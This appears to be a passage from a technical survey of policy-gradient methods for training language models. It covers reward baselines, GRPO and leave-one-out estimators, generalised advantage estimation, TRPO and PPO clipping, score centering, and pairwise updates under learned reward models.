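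Weaver and Tao then justified using the mean as the baseline in one setting. Their learner acts indefinitely, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives less weight to rewards that come longer after an action. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward. This is because each action's score then multiplies a long stream of later rewards, most of which barely depend on that action, so weighting them by its squared score hardly changes their average. In a test system with three states, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at $\gamma=0.4$ and very close to the average at $\gamma=0.99$.

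That argument does not cover a language model that earns one reward per response. There, the gap between the best constant and the mean is

$$b^*-\mathbb E[R]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\|s\|^2\big)}{\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big]},$$

so the mean is optimal only if reward and squared score are uncorrelated. Han and Hu point out that longer responses have larger scores and that length correlates with reward in practice. The mean may therefore be far from $b^*$.

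### Ways to estimate a baseline

Computing $b^*$ exactly requires the size of each response's score, which takes a separate backward pass per response. Most methods use an estimate of the mean reward instead.

The baseline that takes the least compute is a moving average of past rewards. Weaver and Tao's algorithm adds $(R-B)/n$ to its baseline $B$ after the $n$th reward. This gives every prompt the same baseline, which can increase the variance on some of them. Suppose half the prompts give a reward of 11 or 10, the other half give 1 or 0, and the policy is equally likely to get either reward on each prompt. The average is 5.5, which is 5 away from the best constant on every prompt. Compared with using no baseline, the variance falls from 27.56 to 6.25 on the high-reward prompts but rises from 0.0625 to 6.25 on the low-reward ones. A moving average also lags when the reward itself is changing.

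A learned value function predicts the reward from the prompt, or from the prompt and the text so far, so it can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. It requires a second network, which has to adapt as the policy changes. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that training this network on the current batch before computing the advantages makes its predictions depend on the sampled actions. A large enough network can then memorise the rewards and reduce every advantage to zero.

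ReMax, a 2023 method for language models, generates a response by taking the most probable token at every step and uses that response's reward as the baseline. This greedy response does not depend on the random sample, so the update stays unbiased. The method requires generating and scoring one extra response per prompt. In the example above, the greedy baseline is 11 and does slightly worse than the mean.

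The *leave-one-out* baseline uses responses that the learner needs anyway. The policy generates $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j .$$

The responses are independent once the prompt is fixed, so this baseline meets the condition of the proof. Kool, van Hoof and Welling promoted the idea in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), and in later slides Kool and colleagues credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016). The baseline needs no second network, and it cannot go out of date because every response in the group comes from the current policy and gets the current reward.

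An average of a few rewards is noisy. In the example with probability 0.9, Han and Hu's exact variance formulas give the leave-one-out baseline 28 percent more variance than the exact mean with two responses per prompt, 9 percent more with four and 4 percent more with eight. But larger groups mean fewer prompts in a batch of fixed size, which also adds noise.

Many systems subtract the plain group mean $\bar R$, which includes the response's own reward and so violates the condition. The damage is harmless. Since $\bar R=\big(R_i+(G-1)\,b_i\big)/G$,

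$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, which is one half for two responses and seven eighths for eight. If all groups have the same size, the average update keeps its direction, and a larger step size compensates for the shrinkage. Han and Hu therefore regard Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean, as practically equivalent to leave-one-out. This equivalence does not hold for standard GRPO, because it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which differs from group to group.

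These results all assume that the responses come from the policy being trained. In large systems, separate software generates the responses and computes slightly different token probabilities. Developers commonly correct for this by multiplying each token's score by an *importance ratio*, the token's probability under the training policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. With exact ratios, the weighted scores still average zero. But developers often cap the ratios to avoid extreme values. The average is then no longer zero, so adding a constant to every reward can again change the expected update. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean generally leaves a bias when the caps apply token by token. To correct this, they subtract the weighted score's average over the whole vocabulary from each token's weighted score.

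### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline may depend on the action after all if the learner adds back what the subtraction removed:

$$\hat g=\big(R-b(x,y)\big)\,s+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x,y)\big].$$

If $b$ predicted the reward perfectly, the first term would vanish and the second would contain the whole gradient. Calculating the second term requires no new rewards, and it is easy when there are few actions, or when the policy is Gaussian and $b$ is a smooth function of the action. Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported large gains on simulated robots, and one found variance up to a million times lower than with a baseline that depended only on the state.

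Tucker and colleagues checked these claims by splitting the variance into three sources: the states the policy visits, the action it picks there, and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can remove only the noise from picking the action, and an ordinary value function already removes much of that. On a simulated humanoid, later events caused far more noise than the action noise left after subtracting a value function, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. A perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped when a critic was used to reduce the noise from later events. However, learned baselines gave gradient estimates with about the same variance whether or not they depended on the action.

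The published code explained the earlier gains. One method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the formula by a standard deviation but not the second, so the two no longer balanced and the gradient was biased. Once Tucker and colleagues corrected this, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO, the method it was supposed to improve on. The million-fold reduction came from a comparison with a poorly trained value function, and adding a simple state-dependent baseline achieved about as much. The code for the method behind that reduction also fitted its baseline to the current batch before using it. The resulting bias accompanied the best results on the humanoid but made training unstable on HalfCheetah.

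In tests by Tucker and colleagues, a better value function outperformed an action-dependent baseline. The benchmark episodes have a fixed length, so the expected future reward shrinks towards the end, but most value functions ignored this. They had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied it by the discounted time remaining and added a correction for the state. They suggest that action-dependent baselines may still help where a single action decides the outcome, such as a step off a cliff.

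### Baselines also change where learning ends up

Baselines of $b^*+d$ and $b^*-d$ produce the same variance but can lead to very different learning. Suppose two equally likely actions have rewards of 11 and 10, so $b^*$ is 10.5. A baseline of 9.5 gives an update of 0.75 after the better action and −0.25 after the worse one, and a baseline of 11.5 swaps these values. Both baselines give an average update of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. However, the low baseline makes whichever action the policy samples more likely, so repeatedly sampling the worse action increases its probability. The high baseline makes the sampled action less likely, so the same draws push the policy towards the better action.

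*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls these behaviours committal and non-committal. The paper studies them mainly with natural policy gradient, a relative of REINFORCE that, in simple problems like this one, divides the size of each step by the sampled action's probability. The test problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started out strongly favouring the worst. With a baseline of $b^*-0.5$, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some runs with $b^*$ itself. All runs with $b^*+0.5$ or the mean reward as the baseline reached the best action.

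Chung and colleagues also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can fail in such a problem while a noisier one succeeds with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can fail because $b^*$ can fall below 0.7, and every draw of the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the probability of the best action whichever action the policy samples.

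The danger is milder for ordinary REINFORCE. Chung and colleagues proved that it eventually converges to the better action in a problem with two actions and fixed rewards. In their simulations, it could still remain stuck near the worse action when the baseline was too low, and escape can, in theory, be very slow.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows why using the mean reward as a baseline protects natural policy gradient. Suppose the policy draws the same inferior action many times in a row. With positive rewards and no baseline, every draw reinforces that action equally, so the probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially, and there is a real chance that the policy never draws any of them again. With the mean reward as the baseline, each draw reinforces the action less as the policy becomes more certain, because the mean approaches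 that action's own reward. After $t$ draws, the probability of the other actions has fallen no faster than $1/t$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually.

From this, Mei and colleagues proved that the method reaches the best policy with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Reduced variance cannot explain the benefit, because the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes certain, with or without the baseline. Learning can still be slow, despite the guarantee. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, the policy began with 88 percent of its probability on an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97, and took about eight million updates to move away from it. The proof also assumes access to the exact mean reward, which the learner has to estimate in practice.

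These results give the mean an advantage over $b^*$ that does not appear in the variance formula. Late in training, high-reward actions are usually the likely ones and have small scores, so the mean lies above $b^*$, on the non-committal side. This can reverse in language models, where the mean lies below $b^*$ if long responses have both larger scores and higher rewards.

### The optimal token baseline

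Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, returned to the minimum-variance idea for language models that write long answers. They use a different baseline at each position $t$, computed from a group of $N$ responses to the same prompt:

$$\hat B_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_{i,t}\,G_{i,t},\qquad \omega_{i,t}=\frac{W_{i,t}}{W_{1,t}+\dots+W_{N,t}} .$$

Here $G_{i,t}$ is the reward-to-go of response $i$, and $W_{i,t}$ is the sum of $\|s_j\|^2$, the squared length of each token's score, over its tokens up to position $t$. A response therefore counts for more if those tokens have had large scores. To avoid a backward pass for every token, they replace $\|s_j\|^2$ with

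$$1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<j})^2,$$

which needs only the probabilities that the model has already computed. With two possible tokens at 90 and 10 percent, this gives 0.02 for the likely token and 1.62 for the unlikely one. The ratio is 1 to 81, the same as for the squared scores in the example above.

The "optimal" baseline only approximates the exact solution, which contains products of different tokens' scores that take too much computation. The derivation replaces these products by assuming that the scores tend to point in similar directions within a response. But the product of two tokens' scores averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so the assumption cannot hold in general, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

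Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt and a fixed rule for the reward. The models either answered directly or could write and run Python code over up to five turns. The table shows the best score each method reached during training on a test of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Scores are percentages averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

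| Baseline or method | Direct answers (Qwen3-8B) | With Python (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 28.96 | 25.00 |
| GRPO | 31.35 | 27.60 |
| $b^*$ for whole responses, with the same shortcut | 33.13 | 30.63 |
| SimpleTIR, which discards invalid responses | – | 37.91 |
| Optimal token baseline | 37.29 | 41.46 |

The token baseline's margin over the whole-response version was much smaller on the 2025 competition with direct answers, at 30.31 against 30.10. The methods differed more in stability. In the runs with Python, all the other methods eventually collapsed, most within about 100 updates. The gradient's length surged suddenly and accuracy dropped sharply. Training with the token baseline stayed stable, and it performed about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, which saved roughly two thirds of the generated tokens.

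Lower variance may not fully explain the stability. Li and colleagues estimated the variance with the same shortcut that sets the weights, so their measurements don't independently confirm the reduction. The baseline formula also includes each response's own reward. With a plain group mean, this shrinks all advantages equally, but here the factor is $1-\omega_{i,t}$, which shrinks the advantage most for the responses with the largest accumulated scores, especially in small groups. Some of the stability may therefore come from taking smaller steps on those responses, which also introduces a bias that a common step size cannot correct.

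## What do critics and limits on step size add, and what do they cost?

Even with a good baseline, the score of an early action multiplies every later reward, including the effects of luck and mistakes unrelated to that action. A critic can replace some of those later rewards with a prediction, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Limits on step size restrict how far a bad estimate can move the policy, but they don't reduce the noise.

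### The policy gradient theorem

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the average future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions in that state. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

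where $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. If there is a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, later visits count for less. A change of policy also changes which states the policy visits, yet the formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$.

The proof starts from $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. The product rule splits its gradient into a term with $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ and a term with $\nabla_\theta Q^\pi$. The immediate reward and the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta Q^\pi$ is the discounted average of $\nabla_\theta V^\pi$ at the next state. Repeating the split at each later state leaves one $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ term for every state the policy reaches, weighted by how often it gets there.

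REINFORCE uses the sampled reward-to-go $G_t$ in place of $Q^\pi$. $G_t$ is correct on average, but it contains all the randomness of one continuation. A critic learns from many continuations, so its prediction varies less. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* that without a critic, the learner estimates each new gradient from scratch and doesn't use its older data.

Sutton and colleagues identified two conditions under which an imperfect critic still gives the exact gradient. The critic must be the best least-squares fit to $Q^\pi$ on the policy's own states and actions, and its gradient with respect to its parameters must equal the policy's score. Its errors are then orthogonal to the score and cancel on average. For a simple policy whose action preferences are linear in some features, the critic must be linear in the same features, with each feature shifted to average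 zero in each state. It then predicts the advantage $A^\pi=Q^\pi-V^\pi$. The usual critic today, a separate neural network that predicts $V^\pi$, generally doesn't meet these conditions.

The critic must also keep up with the policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis's convergence proof requires the policy's step size to become negligible relative to the critic's, so that the policy barely changes while the critic learns. They proved that the gradient approaches zero for a critic that learns from full returns, if the policy's parameters stay bounded. They could prove only that the gradient repeatedly becomes small for a critic that relies partly on its own predictions, but they expected this kind to work better in practice because its estimates vary much less.

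### Temporal-difference errors and A2C

The *temporal-difference error* compares what the critic predicted before an action with what it predicts afterwards, plus any reward received in between:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If $V$ is exact, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given state and action is that action's advantage. A learner can also wait $k$ steps before trusting the critic:

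$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big)+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k})-V(s_t).$$

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this estimate in A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Several copies of the policy, or "actor", played Atari games in parallel on one ordinary multi-core processor, and each copy updated shared parameters without waiting for the others. The policy and the critic shared every layer except the last. A3C beat the previous best results on Atari in half the training time. A2C is the same method, except that the copies wait for one another before each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that it performed as well as A3C or better.

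### Generalised advantage estimation

Choosing $k$ means choosing between noise and dependence on the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, averaged over all values of $k$ instead, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. The average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference errors:

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

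At $\lambda=0$ this is the one-step error $\delta_t$. At $\lambda=1$ it is the full return minus the critic's prediction, as in REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps and gets a reward of 1 at the end for a correct answer, with $\gamma=1$. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first step, 0.8 before the second and 0.4 before the third. The temporal-difference errors are

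$$\delta_0=0.8-0.5=0.3,\qquad \delta_1=0.4-0.8=-0.4,\qquad \delta_2=1-0.4=0.6 .$$

| Step | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.5 |
| Second | −0.4 | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second step halved the predicted chance of success, but the model recovered. Training with $\lambda=1$ makes that step more likely because the final answer was right, while training with $\lambda=0$ or $0.5$ makes it less likely.

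Whether that is an improvement depends on the critic. Let $e(s)=V(s)-V^\pi(s)$ be its error in state $s$. Substituting this into the formula shows that the critic's errors change the estimate by

$$-e(s_t)+\gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,e(s_{t+l+1}).$$

The first term doesn't bias the gradient because, like any baseline, it depends only on the state before the action. The other errors are at later states, which depend on the action, so they bias the gradient unless $\lambda=1$, where their weight is zero.

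For example, suppose the better of two actions leads to a state worth 0.6 and the worse one to a state worth 0.5, but the critic estimates the worse action's state at 0.8. If the critic is right everywhere else, the worse action seems 0.2 better on average at $\lambda=0$ and 0.05 better at $\lambda=0.5$. The ranking is correct only when $\lambda$ exceeds two thirds. A larger batch does not correct this error. Schulman and colleagues therefore regarded bias as more dangerous than variance, because it can lead the learner to a policy that is not even a local optimum.

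Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces noise, but a value below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic, because it gives less weight to an action's delayed effects. On simulated walking robots, Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. They suggested that lowering $\lambda$ adds less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

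### Reusing samples

Plain REINFORCE discards each batch after one update. Reusing it would save a lot of generation time, but the responses then come from an older policy $\mu$. The same problem arises when one set of machines generates long responses while another keeps updating the model. An importance ratio corrects for the difference:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho(y)\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} .$$

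A response that is twice as likely under the current policy as under $\mu$ gets twice the weight. This estimate is unbiased if $\mu$ can generate every response that the current policy can.

However, the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. Each token's ratio averages 1 under $\mu$. If its variance is $v$ at every position, the average squared ratio of a response with $T$ tokens is $(1+v)^T$. If token ratios typically differ from 1 by 10 percent, $v$ is 0.01, and this average is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. A few responses then outweigh the rest of the batch.

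Most systems therefore multiply each token's score by that token's ratio alone. As Han and Hu explain, this gives an unbiased gradient of a different objective, called a *surrogate*:

$$\hat J(\theta)=\sum_s d^{\mu}(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

The token ratio corrects how often the policy chooses a token after a given prefix, but not how often it reaches that prefix or how the response continues afterwards. Suppose the old policy solved 20 percent of problems when it began with a proof by induction and 50 percent when it began in any other way. The policy has since learned to finish its inductions and now succeeds with them 90 percent of the time. The surrogate still uses the old success rates, so it keeps discouraging induction until new responses arrive.

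At $\pi_\theta=\mu$, the surrogate's gradient equals the true one, and the two diverge as the policy moves away from $\mu$. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves on $\mu$. But Han and Hu point out that the step may not improve on the model being trained. If $\mu$ runs on faster, less precise software and performs worse than that model, the updated policy can be better than $\mu$ and still worse than the model was before the update.

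### TRPO: a limit on the change in the policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how large a step the surrogate can support. They proved that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

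where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. Maximising the right-hand side can never make the policy worse, provided that the advantages are exact.

The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, $C$ is 39,600. A change with a KL divergence of 0.02, roughly what PPO (described below) made in its first update on a simulated hopping robot, would incur a penalty of 792. The surrogate gain can't exceed 100 with these values, so the bound can't guarantee that an update of that size improves the policy. The sharper inequality between distance measures in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on language models, would only halve the penalty.

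Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit and the maximum over states with an average:

$$\max_\theta\;\hat J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\le\kappa .$$

The policies within the limit $\kappa$ form the *trust region*. TRPO solves the problem approximately by treating the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic. The formal guarantee no longer holds under these approximations, though the policy still tended to improve steadily in the paper's experiments. TRPO's KL term measures distance from the previous policy, whereas the KL penalty in language model training usually measures distance from a fixed reference model.

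### PPO: clipping the ratio

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, replaces TRPO's constraint with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code. Let $\rho_t$ be the importance ratio of one action or token. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The table shows the objective for $\epsilon=0.2$.

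| Ratio | Objective for an advantage of +1 | Effect of its gradient | Objective for an advantage of −1 | Effect of its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Raises the probability | −0.8 | None |
| 1 | 1 | Raises the probability | −1 | Lowers the probability |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | None | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

If a token had a probability of 10 percent when the old policy generated it and its advantage is +1, repeated steps on the same batch raise its probability until it passes 12 percent. The token's objective then stays at 1.2, and it contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is −1 instead, the steps lower the probability until it falls below 8 percent. But updates for other tokens may raise this token's probability to 15 percent. The minimum is then the unclipped value, −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

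Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Reusing batches with no limit scored −0.39, because one robot ended up far worse than it began. Clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games. ACER, a more complicated method that also reuses samples, led in 18, and A2C led in one. But by the end of training, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

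These gains come from limiting the damage that noisy gradients do. At a ratio of 1, the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one, so PPO's first step on a fresh batch is as noisy as an ordinary policy-gradient step with the same advantages. If noise gives a bad action a positive advantage, PPO still makes that action more likely until the ratio passes the clip's upper limit. The clip also can't prevent a first step that is too large, because the ratio is still 1 when the learner computes that step. The poor gradient estimates that Ilyas and colleagues measured on simulated robots came from PPO and TRPO themselves.

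Schulman and colleagues also reduced noise in one version of TRPO by changing how they sampled. They returned the simulator to the same state several times, tried different actions there, and used the same random numbers for each continuation.

### Clipped ratios and constants in the reward

With capped ratios, adding a constant to every reward can change the average update. This matters for learned rewards because their zero point is arbitrary.

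Suppose the old policy chose each of two tokens half the time and the current policy chooses the first with probability 0.8. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the scores are 0.2 and −0.8. If the learner caps ratios at 1.2, the average weighted score is

$$0.5\times1.2\times0.2-0.5\times0.4\times0.8=-0.04 .$$

The table gives the average update for the two tokens when the first earns 1 more than the second.

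| Method | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratios | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ratios capped at 1.2 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Capped ratios with score centering | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the cap, adding 10 to both rewards reverses the direction of learning. The correction described earlier, called *score centering*, subtracts this average of −0.04 from each weighted score, so the added constant has no effect. The remaining gap between 0.14 and 0.16 is bias from the cap.

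*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) introduced the method, and Han and Hu analysed it in October 2026. Subtracting the average reward of a group of responses would also solve the problem in this one-token example. It would also work for longer responses if the learner used one capped ratio for the whole response, because the average weighted score would then be a single constant for each prompt.

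With capped token ratios, the group mean is not enough, because the average weighted score changes from prefix to prefix. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt succeed, and one prefix always leads to success. Every response with that prefix has an advantage of +0.5, whatever token comes next. At that position the advantage is just a constant, and in the example above it would change the average update by 0.5 × −0.04 = −0.02. Han and Hu show that these contributions leave a total bias of

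$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\;\sum_t\bar s(h_t)\Big),$$

where $\bar s(h_t)$ is the average weighted score after prefix $h_t$. They recommend the group mean alone with whole-response ratios and score centering with capped token ratios. An exact critic would also remove this bias, as Marek and Ryabinin note, because it would subtract the right constant after each prefix.

With positive rewards, the bias pulls the model towards the policy that generated the responses. Marek and Ryabinin argue that this becomes dangerous when that policy is a slightly distorted copy of the model, such as one with its numbers rounded to save memory. Each update moves the model towards the distorted copy, the system then makes a new distorted copy of the updated model, and the error builds up.

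The tests used REINFORCE with group-centred rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, while the copy that generated the responses was rounded more and more coarsely. With mild rounding, training needed no correction and reached 58 percent accuracy on the training problems. With the coarsest rounding, score centering reached 30 percent, capped ratios 12 percent and every other method less than 5 percent. In a test on a smaller model, where the copy generating responses was up to 64 updates old, score centering worked best together with capped or masked ratios. PPO's clip worked with the old copies but failed with coarse rounding. The distortions were deliberately severe and the responses short, so the gaps between methods may be different in ordinary training. Score centering adds less than 1 percent to the training time.

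Centering does not correct for the old policy's continuations, so it can still fail if the model moves too far. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the responses. Centering with this penalty and capped ratios gave the best final results on all six agent tasks in the paper, including online shopping, games and software engineering. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, it improved on score centering without the penalty by 14.3 percent.

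### What this costs for a language model

PPO with a learned reward and a KL penalty can require four large models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Training the policy and the critic also takes memory for their gradients and optimiser data. The critic is usually about as large as the policy and processes every response. Choi and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimisation. If a fixed rule supplies the reward and there is no KL penalty, only the policy and the critic are needed.

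There are also more settings to tune: $\gamma$, $\lambda$, the clipping range, the number of passes over each batch, and the critic's learning rate. Some matter a good deal. In the robot tests by Schulman and colleagues, widening the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced PPO's score from 0.82 to 0.70. If the reward model keeps changing, the critic must keep relearning its predictions. In later experiments, much of this machinery turned out to be unnecessary for language models.

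A critic that needs less compute may be possible because a language model's internal activity contains information about whether the model is likely to succeed. POISE, the method of Choi and colleagues, fits a linear formula that predicts the expected reward from the policy's internal states and from how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. POISE keeps updating the formula on recent responses during training, which adds negligible compute.

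A baseline predicted from a response's own internal states would depend on that response and bias the gradient. POISE therefore generates two responses to each prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's internal states. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 25.8 percent before training and 50.1 percent after training with POISE, but only 40.7 percent when each response supplied its own baseline. PPO with a full-sized critic reached 49.3 percent, so the main advantage of POISE over PPO here was that it needed fewer computing resources.

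In a broader test on 17 benchmarks, the same model averaged 58.1 percent with POISE. It averaged 56.8 percent with DAPO, a GRPO variant that used eight responses per prompt, and 56.4 percent with a leave-one-out baseline from two responses. POISE predicts one value for the whole response, so unlike PPO's critic, it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. Choi and colleagues trained it only on rewards from automatic correctness checks and left open whether it would work with noisier rewards, such as ratings from another model.

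## What changes when the reward is a trained model that stays fixed?

A frozen reward model gives REINFORCE the fixed reward function that Williams's theorems require. But the zero point of the model's scores is arbitrary, and the policy learns from wrong scores as readily as from correct ones.

### An arbitrary offset for every prompt

Comparisons leave more than one constant undetermined. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so the training loss contains only differences between rewards for that prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if

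$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\delta(x)$$

for some function $\delta$ of the prompt alone. Equivalent functions have the same loss on every possible comparison, so no amount of preference data can choose between them.

The offset $\delta(x)$ contains no information about which response is better, but like any constant in the reward, it adds noise. Normalising rewards over the whole dataset, as the InstructGPT developers and Christiano and colleagues did, sets a single zero point for all prompts, so it cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts. In the earlier example, with rewards of 11 and 10 on half the prompts and 1 and 0 on the rest, a single baseline left a variance of 6.25 on every prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean instead would reduce that variance to zero. The leave-one-out baseline and the group mean also remove the offset exactly, even with two responses per prompt.

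Until the critic has learned the offset $\delta(x)$ for a prompt, part of that offset remains in the advantages. Wu and colleagues proved that PPO can therefore make different updates for two equivalent reward functions, even when it starts from the same critic.

Subtracting the mean to remove the offset can increase the variance, but the increase is small compared with the variance a large offset adds. *Residual Advantage* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose values are $u$ and $-u$, where subtracting the mean quadruples the variance because the best baseline is closer to zero than to the mean. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and a probability of 0.9 for the better action, the variance is 0.014 without a baseline and 0.058 with the mean. Adding an offset of 10.5 gives the earlier rewards of 11 and 10, for which the variance without a baseline was 9.18.

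### Updates from pairs of responses

Pairwise methods build the cancellation into the gradient formula. Start with the policy's exact average reward as the baseline, and write that average as a sum over a second response $y_2$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{y_1}\Big(r(y_1)-\sum_{y_2}\pi_\theta(y_2)\,r(y_2)\Big)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y_1)=\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,s(y_1)\big].$$

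Here $s(y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the prompt is left out to keep the formula short. The two responses are interchangeable, so one can swap their names and average the two versions:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,(s(y_1)-s(y_2))\big].$$

P3O, the method of Wu and colleagues, needs no critic. It compares two responses to the same prompt, and each update makes the higher-rated one more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. On fresh samples, this is the same estimator as leave-one-out with two responses per prompt. To reuse samples, P3O multiplies the estimator by both responses' importance ratios and adds a clip like PPO's.

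On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0 percent of the time and to the starting model's 69.3 percent of the time. These results don't show how much the offset hurt PPO, because P3O also replaced token-by-token updates with updates on whole responses, which may account for part of the gain.

### Random noise and fixed errors

Now suppose that rating the same response twice gives two different rewards. This happens with language models that serve as judges. In *Learning to Present* (2026), which trained a model to make slides, the judge's ratings varied slightly from call to call. Write the observed reward as $R+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, independent of the response. With a baseline $b$, the gradient variance is

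$$\mathbb E\big[(R+\varepsilon-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|g\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|g\|^2}_{\text{variance without the noise}}+\;\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big].$$

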